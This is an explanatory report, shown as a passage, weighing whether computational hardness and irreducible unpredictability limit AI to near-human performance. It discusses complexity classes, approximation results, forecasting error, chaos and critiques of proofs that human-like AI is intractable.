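# Do hard problems cap intelligence near the human level?

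## What the question asks and the ideas it needs

Some problems take more computation than any person or computer can supply, and some outcomes cannot be predicted from any information that anyone could collect. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about where these limits lie. Some think they are close to what people can already do, so even a very advanced AI system would forecast, plan or persuade only a little better than a skilled human. Others think the limits are far higher. If they are close to human ability on most tasks, nobody can build a superintelligence, meaning a system that performs far above the human level on nearly all cognitive tasks.

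The ceiling on a task is the best performance any agent could reach, given the laws of physics and the information and computing power obtainable. Headroom is the gap between the best human performance on the task and that ceiling. It depends on whether the human baseline is one person, the best experts, a large group, or people using machines, and it shrinks as the baseline rises. Because a person may be at the ceiling on one task and far below it on another, a general conclusion about intelligence requires looking at many tasks.

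Some writers call the whole obstacle "irreducible complexity". This use is unrelated to the one in disputes about evolution, where critics of Darwinian theory apply the phrase to biological structures that stop working when any part is missing and that, they argue, could not have arisen by small steps.

### Three separate claims

Arguments about limits on intelligence often conflate three claims that each need their own evidence: that a ceiling exists, that it lies near the human level, and that a small margin above humans would matter little.

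Hardly anyone disputes that there are limits to what intelligence can achieve. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously, lists many. Signals travel no faster than light, erasing information uses energy, and every measurement has finite precision. Experiments on organisms and economies run in real time unless someone can simulate them well enough. The report adds that it is hard to tell from such limits whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible. A limit can also be far above the human level, as the speed of light is far above the speed of any runner.

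Showing that a ceiling lies near the human level requires estimates of both the ceiling and the human score on the same task. General theorems seldom provide either number.

The claim that a small margin would matter little is about effects in the world, which no theorem in computer science covers. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the writer Gwern Branwen, sets out the argument from hard problems as a chain of premises. The first premises are that most tasks an agent faces are computationally difficult and that anyone can solve difficult tasks only at small sizes, so the best agent will solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals. The remaining premises are that solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward, and that slightly greater rewards have only small long-term effects. These could be false even if the premises about computation were true. In an auction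 or a patent race, for example, the agent that is slightly ahead takes the whole prize. Someone could therefore accept a low ceiling on intelligence and still expect the small improvement that remains possible to have large effects.

### Two ways for headroom to be small

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an investigation for the research group AI Impacts, describe two situations in which a machine could hardly improve on people. In the first, the task is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly. Their example is tic-tac-toe, where a careful adult never loses, so even a perfect opponent can do no better than draw. In the second, which they call a "low ceiling", the task is so hard that nobody, including a superintelligence, can do it well. Guessing the numbers in a fair lottery is an example.

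The rest of this report concerns only the low ceiling. People have mastered tic-tac-toe, but that is no evidence of a barrier to intelligence. The distinction also helps in reading test results, where the two situations can look alike because the best machine and the best human score the same in both. They differ in how many errors remain. Careful tic-tac-toe players make almost none, while lottery players are nearly always wrong. A test on which experts already score close to full marks cannot show whether anything could be more capable than they are.

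Heninger and Johnson define "superintelligence" as something with arbitrarily great cognitive ability, memory and computing power, bound only by physical law, so any limit on it also holds for every weaker system. They think that many tasks undoubtedly leave ample room to outperform humans and that a low ceiling is provable for some, so they do not conclude that people are near the top in general.

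### Too much computation

A task can be intrinsically difficult because it takes too much computation or because information is missing. Planning a delivery round is difficult because of the computation it takes. The map shows every distance, so no information is missing, but there are 181,440 possible round trips for ten stops and about 60 million billion for twenty. Predicting the roll of a die is difficult because information is missing, and a faster computer does not help someone who has not seen how the die was thrown.

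Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) describes a large case of the route problem, which mathematicians call the travelling salesman problem. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden that was 855,597 units long. Anyone with the data could check that length by adding up the distances. By June researchers had proved that no tour could be shorter than 855,528 units, so Helsgaun's could be improved by at most 69 units, less than a hundredth of one per cent. In May 2004, fourteen months after he found it, they proved that his tour was the shortest, so there had been no headroom above it all along. The proof took a computation equal to about 85 years on a single machine.

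Checking an answer, finding a good one and proving that no better one exists thus take very different amounts of computation. Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, usually written *n*. A method runs in polynomial time if its steps grow no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, eventually outpaces any fixed power of *n*. At *n* = 100, *n*² is 10,000 steps, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, which would take a machine that performs a billion steps a second some 40 trillion years.

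P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some method can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that can be checked in polynomial time. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) compares NP problems to jigsaw puzzles and Sudoku, which are easy to check once solved. The question "Is there a tour of these places shorter than 900,000 units?" is in NP because one such tour proves that the answer is "yes." A "no" answer has no obvious short proof, and failing to find such a tour does not show that none exists.

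Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same. If they are, some algorithm would solve giant Sudokus, plan the world's shipping and automate the proofs of theorems (Quanta Magazine, 2023). If they differ, many problems that are solvable in principle will stay out of reach in practice. The test cases are the NP-complete problems. Every problem in NP reduces to each of them, so a polynomial-time method for one would give a polynomial-time method for all of NP. The decision version of the travelling salesman problem is NP-complete, and so is 3-SAT. In 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether some setting of a group of on-off switches meets every condition in a list. Each condition names three switches and is met if at least one of them is in the position given for it.

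Most specialists expect that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. In November 2026 an Anthropic proof showed that VP and VNP differ. These classes are the counterparts of P and NP for computations that use only addition and multiplication. *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, explains that the result leaves P versus NP open because circuits that only add and multiply may be much weaker than ordinary computers, so a task can be hard for them without being hard in general.

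Calling a problem "hard" therefore usually rests on informed belief, and some of these beliefs are better supported than others. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives two reasons to think that P and NP differ. Many people have tried and failed to find a polynomial-time method for an NP-complete problem, and such a method would make every other problem in NP easy too, which seems too much to hope for. 3SUM is the problem of finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of *n* numbers. Specialists widely believed that no method could solve it in substantially fewer than *n*² steps, but only the record of failed attempts supported that belief. New results from AI companies had overturned it by the time the post appeared in November 2026.

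Another belief about hardness was refuted in October 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every method for 3-SAT needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of switches. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that an OpenAI algorithm needs fewer, though the number still outgrows every polynomial. The algorithm doesn't improve on the best methods for the travelling salesman problem, which still take roughly 2ⁿ steps. 3-SAT therefore doesn't require exponential time, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for it.

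P and NP also concern the worst case, meaning the number of steps a method takes on the hardest inputs of a given size. The average case is the number it takes on typical inputs, which can be far smaller. Quicksort, a common sorting method, can take on the order of *n*² steps on a badly arranged list, or about a trillion for a million items. On a typical list it takes roughly *n* times the logarithm of *n*, which is in the tens of millions. *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that a proof that a problem is hard in the worst case concerns methods that must solve arbitrary instances of it. The instances an agent actually meets may be easier, or an approximate answer may be enough.

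Undecidable problems are harder still, since no amount of computation solves them in general. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program will ever stop. If a checker always gave the right verdict, a programmer could write a program that applies the checker to its own code and does the opposite, looping forever on the verdict "stops" and stopping on the verdict "loops". The verdict would be wrong either way, so no such checker can exist. Here too, the proof rules out only a method that works for every case. Many individual programs obviously stop, and a better reasoner might settle many cases that people cannot.

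### Missing information

When the available information does not settle an outcome, even a perfect predictor will make some errors. These are called irreducible error. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor attribute irreducible error to the inherent randomness of the phenomenon. Limits on measurement also leave outcomes uncertain, especially in chaotic systems, where small errors about the present grow exponentially.

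A common measure of accuracy in forecasting is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities a forecaster states and the outcomes, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

If an event has a true probability of 0.7, a perfect forecaster says 0.7. Seven times in ten the event happens, and the squared gap between forecast and outcome is 0.3², or 0.09. The other three times, the squared gap is 0.7², or 0.49. The expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A person who says 0.6 can expect 0.7 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.22, which is 0.01 worse.

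The general rule is short. If the true probability is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The part *p*(1 − *p*), here 0.21, is irreducible error, which no skill can remove. The part (*q* − *p*)² comes from the forecaster's own mistake, and because the mistake is squared, a modest one adds very little to the score. The 0.01 it adds here is also hard to detect. The scores vary so much by chance that it would take roughly 340 independent questions of this kind for the perfect forecaster's expected lead to reach two standard errors, a usual threshold for telling skill from luck.

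A gap of 0.01 in the forecasting score can still be worth a good deal of money. Suppose a market prices a one-dollar bet on the event at 60 cents, in line with the person who says 0.6. The bet is worth 70 cents on average, so a buyer who knows the true probability expects a profit of about 17 per cent on each purchase. A difference that looks negligible in the score can therefore yield a large profit, so how close the ceiling is and how much the remaining margin matters need separate arguments.

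The "true probability" of 0.7 is also relative to some body of information. Suppose a poll that neither forecaster has read sorts events of this kind into two equally common groups, one with a probability of 0.9 and the other with 0.5, so that the average is still 0.7. Someone who forecasts from the poll can expect a score of 0.09 on the first group and 0.25 on the second, or 0.17 overall. That is 0.04 better than the supposedly perfect forecaster, and four times the perfect forecaster's advantage over the person who said 0.6. If the poll is obtainable, the best achievable expected score was always 0.17. The accuracy of an estimate of irreducible error therefore depends on correctly judging what an agent could have found out.

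### Who holds which position

Keith Adams, an engineer who helped start Facebook's AI laboratory, defends the position from computational hardness. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026), he argues that intractable problems limit any AI system, however clever, just as they limit people. Narayanan and Kapoor defend the position from unpredictability. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that people are essentially at the limit set by irreducible error in forecasting and persuasion. Genewein and colleagues hold that the ceiling is distant. They think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if large collectives of AI systems are counted.

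## The case from computational hardness

The argument from hardness starts with how fast the work grows as a problem gets larger. Suppose a problem with *n* items takes 2ⁿ steps, so each extra item doubles the work. Ten extra items multiply the work by 1,024, so a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more items in the same time. If the problem takes *n*² steps instead, the faster computer can handle an input about 32 times as large, since 32² is roughly 1,000.

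A machine that performs a billion steps a second takes about twelve days to perform 10¹⁵ steps. The table gives the largest input that this machine, and one a thousand times as fast, could finish in that time. The expression *n*! means 1 × 2 × 3 × … × *n*, the number of ways to order *n* stops.

| Steps needed | Largest input with 10¹⁵ steps | Largest input with 10¹⁸ steps |
|---|---|---|
| *n*² | about 32 million | 1 billion |
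| *n*³ | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 2ⁿ | 49 | 59 |
| *n*! | 17 | 19 |

If the slower machine stands for a person and the faster one for an advanced AI system, the AI can solve much larger problems than the person when the number of steps grows as *n*² or *n*³, but only slightly larger ones when it grows as *n*! or 2ⁿ. People who argue from hardness think many of the most important tasks require a number of steps that grows like 2ⁿ.

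In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam uses chemistry to argue that an AI could not improve itself explosively, but his example bears on hard problems generally. Chemists have modelled molecules on computers since the 1950s, and a dollar now buys trillions of times as much computing as it did then, yet the work is still difficult. An exact model requires solving the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, and the computation needed grows so fast that nobody attempts it for more than a few electrons. Chemists use approximations instead, but even for the fastest and least accurate of these, the number of steps grows roughly as the square of the molecule's size.

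Only part of this example supports a low ceiling. If a method takes 2ⁿ steps, a trillion times more computing lets it handle about 40 more items. If it takes *n*² steps, the same increase allows molecules a million times as large. A more accurate method that many chemists treat as their standard takes roughly *n*⁷ steps, so the increase allows molecules about 50 times as large. The benefit of extra computing therefore depends heavily on how much accuracy the chemist needs.

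In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh makes the general argument that even exponential improvement in machines cannot overcome computational complexity. If solving a problem with n items takes 2ⁿ steps and computing power doubles every two years, the largest problem a machine can solve in a given time grows by one item every two years. If the number of steps rises faster than exponentially, the solvable size grows even more slowly, and no increase in power makes an undecidable problem decidable.

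Adams adds that cleverness does not help either. Complexity theory applies to any machine that works on the principles of known computers, and its classification of a problem takes into account every possible method of solving it, including methods nobody has thought of yet. One of his examples is choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag with a weight limit. This problem is NP-complete, and people who plan budgets or load cargo face versions of it.

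*Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, who describes intelligence as a huge collection of tasks of widely differing complexity. He thinks that people who can push back the boundary of hard problems need never fear running out of work, because some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers.

In its strongest form, the argument is that planning, design and mathematical proof all involve searching through combinations, whose number grows exponentially with the size of the task. The difficulty is in the problem itself, so a better mind cannot remove it. If each added item doubles the number of combinations, a machine with a million times people's computing power could handle only about twenty more items than people can.

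### What mathematicians have proved and what they conjecture

Some limits on computation don't depend on any unproved assumption. The halting problem is undecidable, meaning no program can solve it in every case. The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965, shows that computers can solve more problems when given sufficiently more time. For instance, some problems can be solved in about *n*³ steps but not in *n*², and some can be solved in exponential time but not in polynomial time.

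The proof resembles the one for the halting problem. A programmer fixes a time limit and writes a program, D, that takes the code of any other program, runs that program with its own code as input until the limit, and returns the opposite of its answer. Every program that always finishes within the limit gives a different answer from D when the input is its own code, so none of them can do what D does. D needs only slightly more time than the limit.

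D is an artificial example, but a natural one is chess on an *n* by *n* board, with more pieces to match and without the rule that ends long games in a draw. Deciding whether a player can force a win takes exponential time in general, whether or not P equals NP. This theorem describes how the time grows with the board, so it does not rule out a machine that beats every human on the ordinary board. Myhrvold cites chess and Go as games in which machines have surpassed people, and Branwen replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that these games are hard in the same sense that is supposed to keep mathematics out of reach.

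Most of the problems in the argument, including the travelling salesman problem, 3-SAT and loading Adams's bag, are hard only if P and NP differ, a conjecture that Adams acknowledges is unproved.

Even a proof that no polynomial-time method exists for these problems would not establish the figure of ten extra items, because many running times lie between polynomial and exponential. If the running time were 2 to the power √*n*, for example, 10¹⁵ steps would be enough for about 2,500 items and 10¹⁸ steps for about 3,600, so a thousandfold increase in computing would add about 1,100 items. The figure of ten requires the stronger belief that running time grows exponentially with the number of items. For 3-SAT, the OpenAI algorithm that Computational Complexity described in 2026 has refuted that belief.

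Cryptography looks like the best practical evidence for the argument, and Adams relies on it. A well-designed code forces an attacker to solve a hard problem to read a message without the key. If the only attack is to try every key, each binary digit added to the key doubles the work, so the defender can cancel a thousandfold increase in the attacker's computing power by adding ten digits. But cryptography needs problems whose typical cases are hard, which is a stronger requirement than P ≠ NP, because a code that is secure only for a few unusual keys is useless. Nobody has proved that any such problem exists, so a new method could break a code that everyone trusts.

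### Problems that resist approximation

One reply is that people seldom need a perfect answer. Walsh accepts that much of AI consists of heuristics, rules of thumb that work well in practice on problems that are intractable in the worst case. He adds that heuristics have limits too, and that even a superhuman intelligence will be unable to find good approximate solutions to some classes of problems.

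A 3-SAT condition fails only if all three of its switches are in the wrong position. Someone who sets every switch by tossing a coin gets all three wrong one time in eight, so coin tossing meets seven-eighths of the conditions on average, or 87.5 per cent. In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that, if P and NP differ, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to meet any fixed share above seven-eighths, such as 87.6 per cent, in every list of conditions that some setting meets in full.

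In the worst case, a superintelligence limited to polynomial time could guarantee almost no improvement over random choice. This low ceiling is the best support complexity theory offers for the argument that hard problems cap intelligence near the human level.

Other NP-hard problems are much easier to approximate. In the 1990s Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell independently found polynomial-time methods for the travelling salesman problem on a flat map with straight-line distances. These methods guarantee a tour within any chosen percentage of the shortest length, although a smaller percentage takes longer. So we can't infer how well a problem can be approximated just from the fact that it is NP-hard.

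### How many tasks are hard in practice

In Branwen's reconstruction, the argument begins with the premise that most tasks an intelligent agent faces are computationally hard. The theorems behind this premise concern exact answers in the worst case, and Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists ways to manage without exact answers or worst-case guarantees.

One way around a hardness result is to rely on typical inputs being easier than the worst ones, as they are for quicksort. The simplex method, which companies use to allocate resources, can take exponential time on specially constructed inputs but finishes quickly on most real ones. Another way is to specialise. Sorting *n* items by comparing pairs takes on the order of *n* times the logarithm of *n* steps. But someone with a million whole-number exam marks between 0 and 100 can drop each mark into one of 101 boxes and finish in about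 a million steps.

Randomised methods accept a small risk of error in return for speed. A standard test for whether a large number is prime makes a random check that misses a non-prime at most one time in four. Twenty independent checks reduce the risk to less than one in a trillion. Randomness probably does not help with NP-complete problems, however. Most specialists believe that any problem a randomised method can solve in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial time without randomness.

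An agent can also change the problem. A warehouse robot can follow barcodes on the floor if it cannot see as well as a person. Branwen's most telling case is espionage, where someone who steals an encryption key does not need to solve the hard problem. According to documents that Edward Snowden leaked, the US National Security Agency got round encryption by stealing keys, tapping cables between data centres, and intercepting computers in the post to implant hardware.

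Protein structure prediction gets around computational hardness in several of these ways. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and Naam lists protein folding among the problems researchers had worked on for decades. Finding the lowest-energy shape of an arbitrary chain is NP-hard even in simplified models. Yet in a blind international test in 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many protein shapes about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. By 2022 DeepMind had published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins.

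AlphaFold 2 did not disprove the hardness result. It learned from shapes that laboratories had already measured, and it gives approximate answers for proteins found in nature. These proteins are a special group. Many fold within seconds in a cell, and evolution has favoured chains that fold reliably. The theorem covers every possible chain, including those that would never settle into their lowest-energy shape. Before 2020, someone who knew only that protein folding was NP-hard would have had little basis for judging how well a machine could predict protein shapes.

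Approximate answers and easy cases do not always help. A code-breaker cannot use a key that is 99 per cent correct, and the designer of the code has deliberately avoided easy cases. The premise is therefore true of some tasks, especially those in which an opponent chooses the problem. Complexity theory does not establish how many important tasks are like this.

### How large a hard problem can be

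The second premise, that no one can solve hard tasks except at small sizes, is false by a wide margin for the travelling salesman problem. If finding the shortest tour of n points took 2ⁿ steps, 85,900 points would require a number of steps almost 26,000 digits long. Yet researchers have found a tour of 85,900 points, taken from the layout of a computer chip, and proved that it is the shortest. Their program calculated lower limits on tour length and used them to rule out enormous groups of tours at once, instead of checking each tour.

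Even larger problems can be solved approximately. *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports that by 2007 researchers had a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible, an excess of at most 474 metres in every 1,000 kilometres. No agent, however intelligent, could shorten the tour by more than that. The headroom is tiny because, as in tic-tac-toe, people are already at or near the best possible result, in this case with the help of computers.

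Planning problems can be even larger. The essay quotes results from the computer scientist Jussi Rintanen, who in 2012 described a program that translates planning tasks into lists of conditions that a set of on-off switches must meet. One task about satellites became a list of about 70 million conditions on nearly 20 million switches. The program found a plan in 14.5 seconds, not counting the time spent on translation, and never had to undo a choice. Random 3-SAT lists with about 4.3 conditions per switch are much harder at a small fraction of that size, so size is a poor guide to how hard a particular case is.

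### How far ahead a better agent could get

The third premise is that if no one can solve large cases of a task, the best agent will solve only slightly larger cases than its rivals. Branwen objects that complexity theory leaves out constant factors, such as hardware speed and code quality, which can make one program thousands of times as fast as another. A powerful agent can also acquire more computers.

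This objection is weak where running time really does grow as 2ⁿ. A thousandfold speedup then lets a program handle only about ten more items, whether the speedup comes from careful programming or better hardware. The objection is stronger where running time grows as *n*² or *n*³, because the same speedup lets the program handle about 32 or 10 times as many items, respectively.

A better method can achieve much more than a faster machine. A computer that checks one complete route per step can find the shortest tour of 18 places in 10¹⁵ steps by trying every route. With a thousand times as many steps, it can handle only 20 places. In 1962 Richard Bellman, and independently Michael Held and Richard Karp, published a method that builds the best long routes out of the best short ones and takes roughly *n*²2ⁿ steps. Given enough memory, it can handle 39 places in 10¹⁵ steps. The methods that solved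 the 85,900-point problem have no better worst-case guarantee than this one, but they did far better on that problem.

Many of the largest improvements on the travelling salesman problem came from people who thought of better methods, and an agent that was better at inventing methods might find more of them. This counts against a stronger claim that Roman Yampolskiy made in earlier work and repeats in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017). He argues that if classes such as P and NP differ, some problems will only ever have approximate solutions, and that these will improve through extra hardware, not higher intelligence.

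The third premise therefore holds only where no substantially better method exists. Nobody has proved how much better a method for NP-complete problems could be, so the premise depends on the same kind of conjecture as the claim that these problems are hard.

### Hardness applies to brains too

Even if all these conjectures are true and many important tasks are hard in practice, the ceiling on intelligence could still be far above the human level. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, making this point. He argues that if P and NP differ, the limit applies to every ordinary computer and plausibly to human brains as well, so we can't infer from it any difference between people and machines. To overtake humanity, machines would need only better heuristics than the imperfect ones people evolved, not a way to solve arbitrary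 NP problems in polynomial time.

To know how much headroom there is, one must therefore measure human performance as well as the difficulty of the problem. If a task really does take 2ⁿ steps for n items, a person working by hand at one step a second, without rest, would finish about a million steps in twelve days, enough for 19 items. The billion-step-a-second machine in the table would reach 49 in the same time. That is only 30 more items for a billion times the speed, as the argument from hardness predicts, but the machine still solves problems more than twice as large. One step a second understates human speed on tasks such as vision, where the brain does a great deal of unconscious processing. The example shows only that the gap between person and machine isn't necessarily small when the number of steps grows steeply, if the human starting point is low.

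Not everyone who argues from hardness claims that people are near the ceiling. Walsh, who argued against the idea of runaway growth in intelligence, wrote in 2016 that he expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. He sees no reason to think that human intelligence is at or close to a limit, or that the limits must be far above it. Yampolskiy replies that a system can be superintelligent without solving undecidable problems, since there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty.

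The same consideration weakens Myhrvold's conclusion. If hard problems are inexhaustible, there will always be work left to do on them, but complexity theory gives no reason to expect humans to do it rather than computers, because problems that are hard for computers are hard for people too.

### A proof about learning to be human-like

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that using machine learning to build a system with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. They try to derive this limit, which would keep machines below the human level, directly from a theorem.

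The paper's thought experiment involves an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many error-free examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them, and she can use any learning method, present or future. Her task, which the paper calls AI-by-Learning, is to find a program of limited size whose behaviour is human-like slightly more often than chance.

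Formally, *s* is a situation that takes up to *n* binary digits to describe, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours that people might show in *s*. A program that picks behaviours at random is human-like with probability |*B*ₛ|/|*B*|. Dr Ingenia's program *A* must satisfy

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

The margin ε(*n*) may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of *n*. For example, if one behaviour in four is human-like, *n* is 1,000 and the margin is 1/*n*, then a score of 25.1 per cent is enough. She also need not succeed every time, as long as her chance of success shrinks no faster than the same limit allows.

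The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives examples that each pair a binary string with a yes-or-no label, and must decide which of two cases holds, given a promise that one of them does. Either some efficient program below a given size predicts every label, or no program below that size does noticeably better than guessing. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard.

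van Rooij and colleagues then suppose that a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists. They give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance as though the strings were situations and the labels were human behaviour. They run it many times, test each resulting program on new examples and keep the best. If the best program clearly beats guessing, a perfect program must exist, and if it does not, none does. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance. Since the latter is intractable, provided that randomised methods cannot solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time, so is the former.

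The paper concludes from this that AI systems produced in the near future will be "decoys" that look human-like in loose tests but fail strict ones, and that improving them will not close the gap. It says the same would hold for large parts of cognition, such as language, reasoning and perception. In June 2026 van Rooij and Guest still maintained, in Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, that even astronomical resources would not bring AI systems close to human-level cognition.

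Michael Guerzhoy's *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) identifies a gap in the proof. The examples are supposed to be human behaviour, but the reduction needs a learning method that works on examples from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. A method could succeed on human behaviour and fail on the strange sources that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard. Human behaviour has a lot of structure. People's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. If the theorem is about arbitrary sources, it shows only that some functions are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

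To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that researchers use to test image recognition. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also imply that no machine can learn to classify these images, which machines have done successfully since 2012. It would even rule out learning the trivial task of telling whether an image is brighter or darker than a fixed level. Similarly, deciding whether switches can be set to satisfy a list of conditions is NP-complete in general, but a polynomial-time method exists if each condition involves only two switches.

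A defender of the theorem might answer that people can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour does include arbitrary functions. Guerzhoy doubts they can do this in their heads, because working memory is small. People who follow long procedures usually write down the intermediate steps, and a learner that sees those steps has an easier task. Hiding the steps can make the task impossible, but in the same uninteresting way that it is impossible to predict a message encrypted with a secret random key.

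Guerzhoy also rejects the claim that Dr Ingenia's ideal conditions make the result a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Perfect data makes her task easier than real engineering, but having to succeed on every possible source makes it harder. He does not claim to have proved that learning human behaviour is tractable. His objection defeats the published proof but leaves open whether someone could find another. A new proof would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and allow for learning methods whose built-in assumptions suit that behaviour.

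Evolution is another reason to doubt that general intelligence is too hard to find. *10 quick takes about AGI* notes that evolution produced human reasoning by trial and error, which puts an upper limit on how hard the search can be. That limit is high, because the search took billions of years across a whole planet, and evolution's success does not show that learning from examples of behaviour would work.

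Even a sound version of the theorem would not cap ability. It concerns how closely a machine matches what people do, and a machine can fail to match people because it does better. A chess program that beats every human player would still score badly on human-likeness in many positions.

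## The case from unpredictability

More computing power doesn't help when the information needed to answer a question is missing. In an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they argue that many important tasks have high irreducible error of this kind and that people already perform close to the limit it sets, so extra capability would improve performance little.

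Narayanan and Kapoor consider chess a misleading guide. They think machines dominate it because it rewards fast calculation, and speed is one of the few important limits on human ability. Most areas of life don't require such speed. Where they do, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep control of the whole. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to far outperform people on relatively few real-world cognitive tasks.

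"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not "be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)", particularly when the humans work in teams, and especially when those teams have simple automated tools. It makes the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

The condition about self-interest excludes many tests of AI persuasion. Some only ask people whether they believe a claim at the end of a conversation, which requires no sacrifice. Others ask them to donate a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor think such results are weak evidence of whether an AI could talk someone into a dangerous act.

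They also admit that it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses. One is poor calibration in forecasting, where events to which people give a 70 per cent chance may happen only 60 per cent of the time. Another is limited patience in persuasion. If an AI won only because it was better calibrated or never tired, it would be unclear from the wording of the predictions whether it had "meaningfully" outperformed people.

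Even if irreducible error is high, people may not be near the ceiling, because that also depends on how well they perform. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their essay as the statement of a worldview, and they measure neither irreducible error nor human performance in it. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* considers a similar claim, that simple statistical models may already forecast about as well as anything can, and ends up doubting it. The best-understood examples of irreducible error come from physics, where researchers can calculate how quickly a prediction fails.

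### How small errors grow

In a chaotic system, two almost identical starting states soon lead to very different outcomes. If the error in measuring the starting state is *e*₀, the error after a time *t* is roughly

*e*(*t*) = *e*₀ × exp(*kt*),

where *k* is the growth rate. The error doubles every (ln 2)/*k* units of time. If a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size *E*, it lasts for

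*T* = (1/*k*) × ln(*E*/*e*₀).

The measurement error appears only inside the logarithm, so dividing it by ten adds the same amount of time to the forecast however precise the measurements already were. If errors double every two days, the gain is 2 × log₂10, or about 6.6 days. A forecast that lasted ten days would last about 16.6 days with measurements ten times as precise, and about 30 days with measurements a thousand times as precise.

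In *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) considers a ball bouncing without friction between three round disks arranged in a triangle. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 centimetres, and the gaps *L* between them are 5 centimetres. The player tries to keep the ball between the disks for as long as possible. Two paths that differ slightly in position strike the curved edge of a disk at slightly different angles. If the angles differ by dθ, the paths leave the disk in directions that differ by 2dθ, and they separate further as they cross the gap. At the next disk, the distance between them is at least 2*L*/*R*, or five, times what it was.

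Suppose someone knows the ball's position to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres. Twelve bounces multiply the error by 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. Knowing the position more precisely would not help, because quantum mechanics would then make the ball's speed less certain. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball's path for more than 12 bounces.

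His calculation proves that a limit exists, but how far below it people are depends on how well they can aim. A player who places the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre loses track of it at about the fourth bounce. An agent with atomic precision could follow it to the twelfth, three times as far, although it would have to aim a million times as accurately to do so.

### When better measurement stops helping

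In ordinary chaos, better measurement always extends the forecast, even if each extra week takes far more effort than the last. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that some flows have a fixed horizon, beyond which no forecast can extend unless the initial error is removed completely. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains that Lorenz meant this by the butterfly effect. The better-known equations that Lorenz published in 1963 don't have such a horizon.

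Small things change faster than large ones. Forecast errors in the position and strength of a storm system double about every three days. Errors in the clouds within it double sooner, and errors in the eddies within a cloud double sooner still. The errors also spread from eddies to clouds and from clouds to the storm.

Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes, about 10 kilometres wide in the best global models, and treat the air in each box as uniform. Palmer imagines that such a model, given perfect observations, can forecast storm systems seven days ahead. Halving the width of the boxes removes some of the error, but the errors that remain are in smaller features and grow twice as fast. The improvement therefore adds only half of seven days. The next halving adds a quarter of seven days, and so on:

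7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days.

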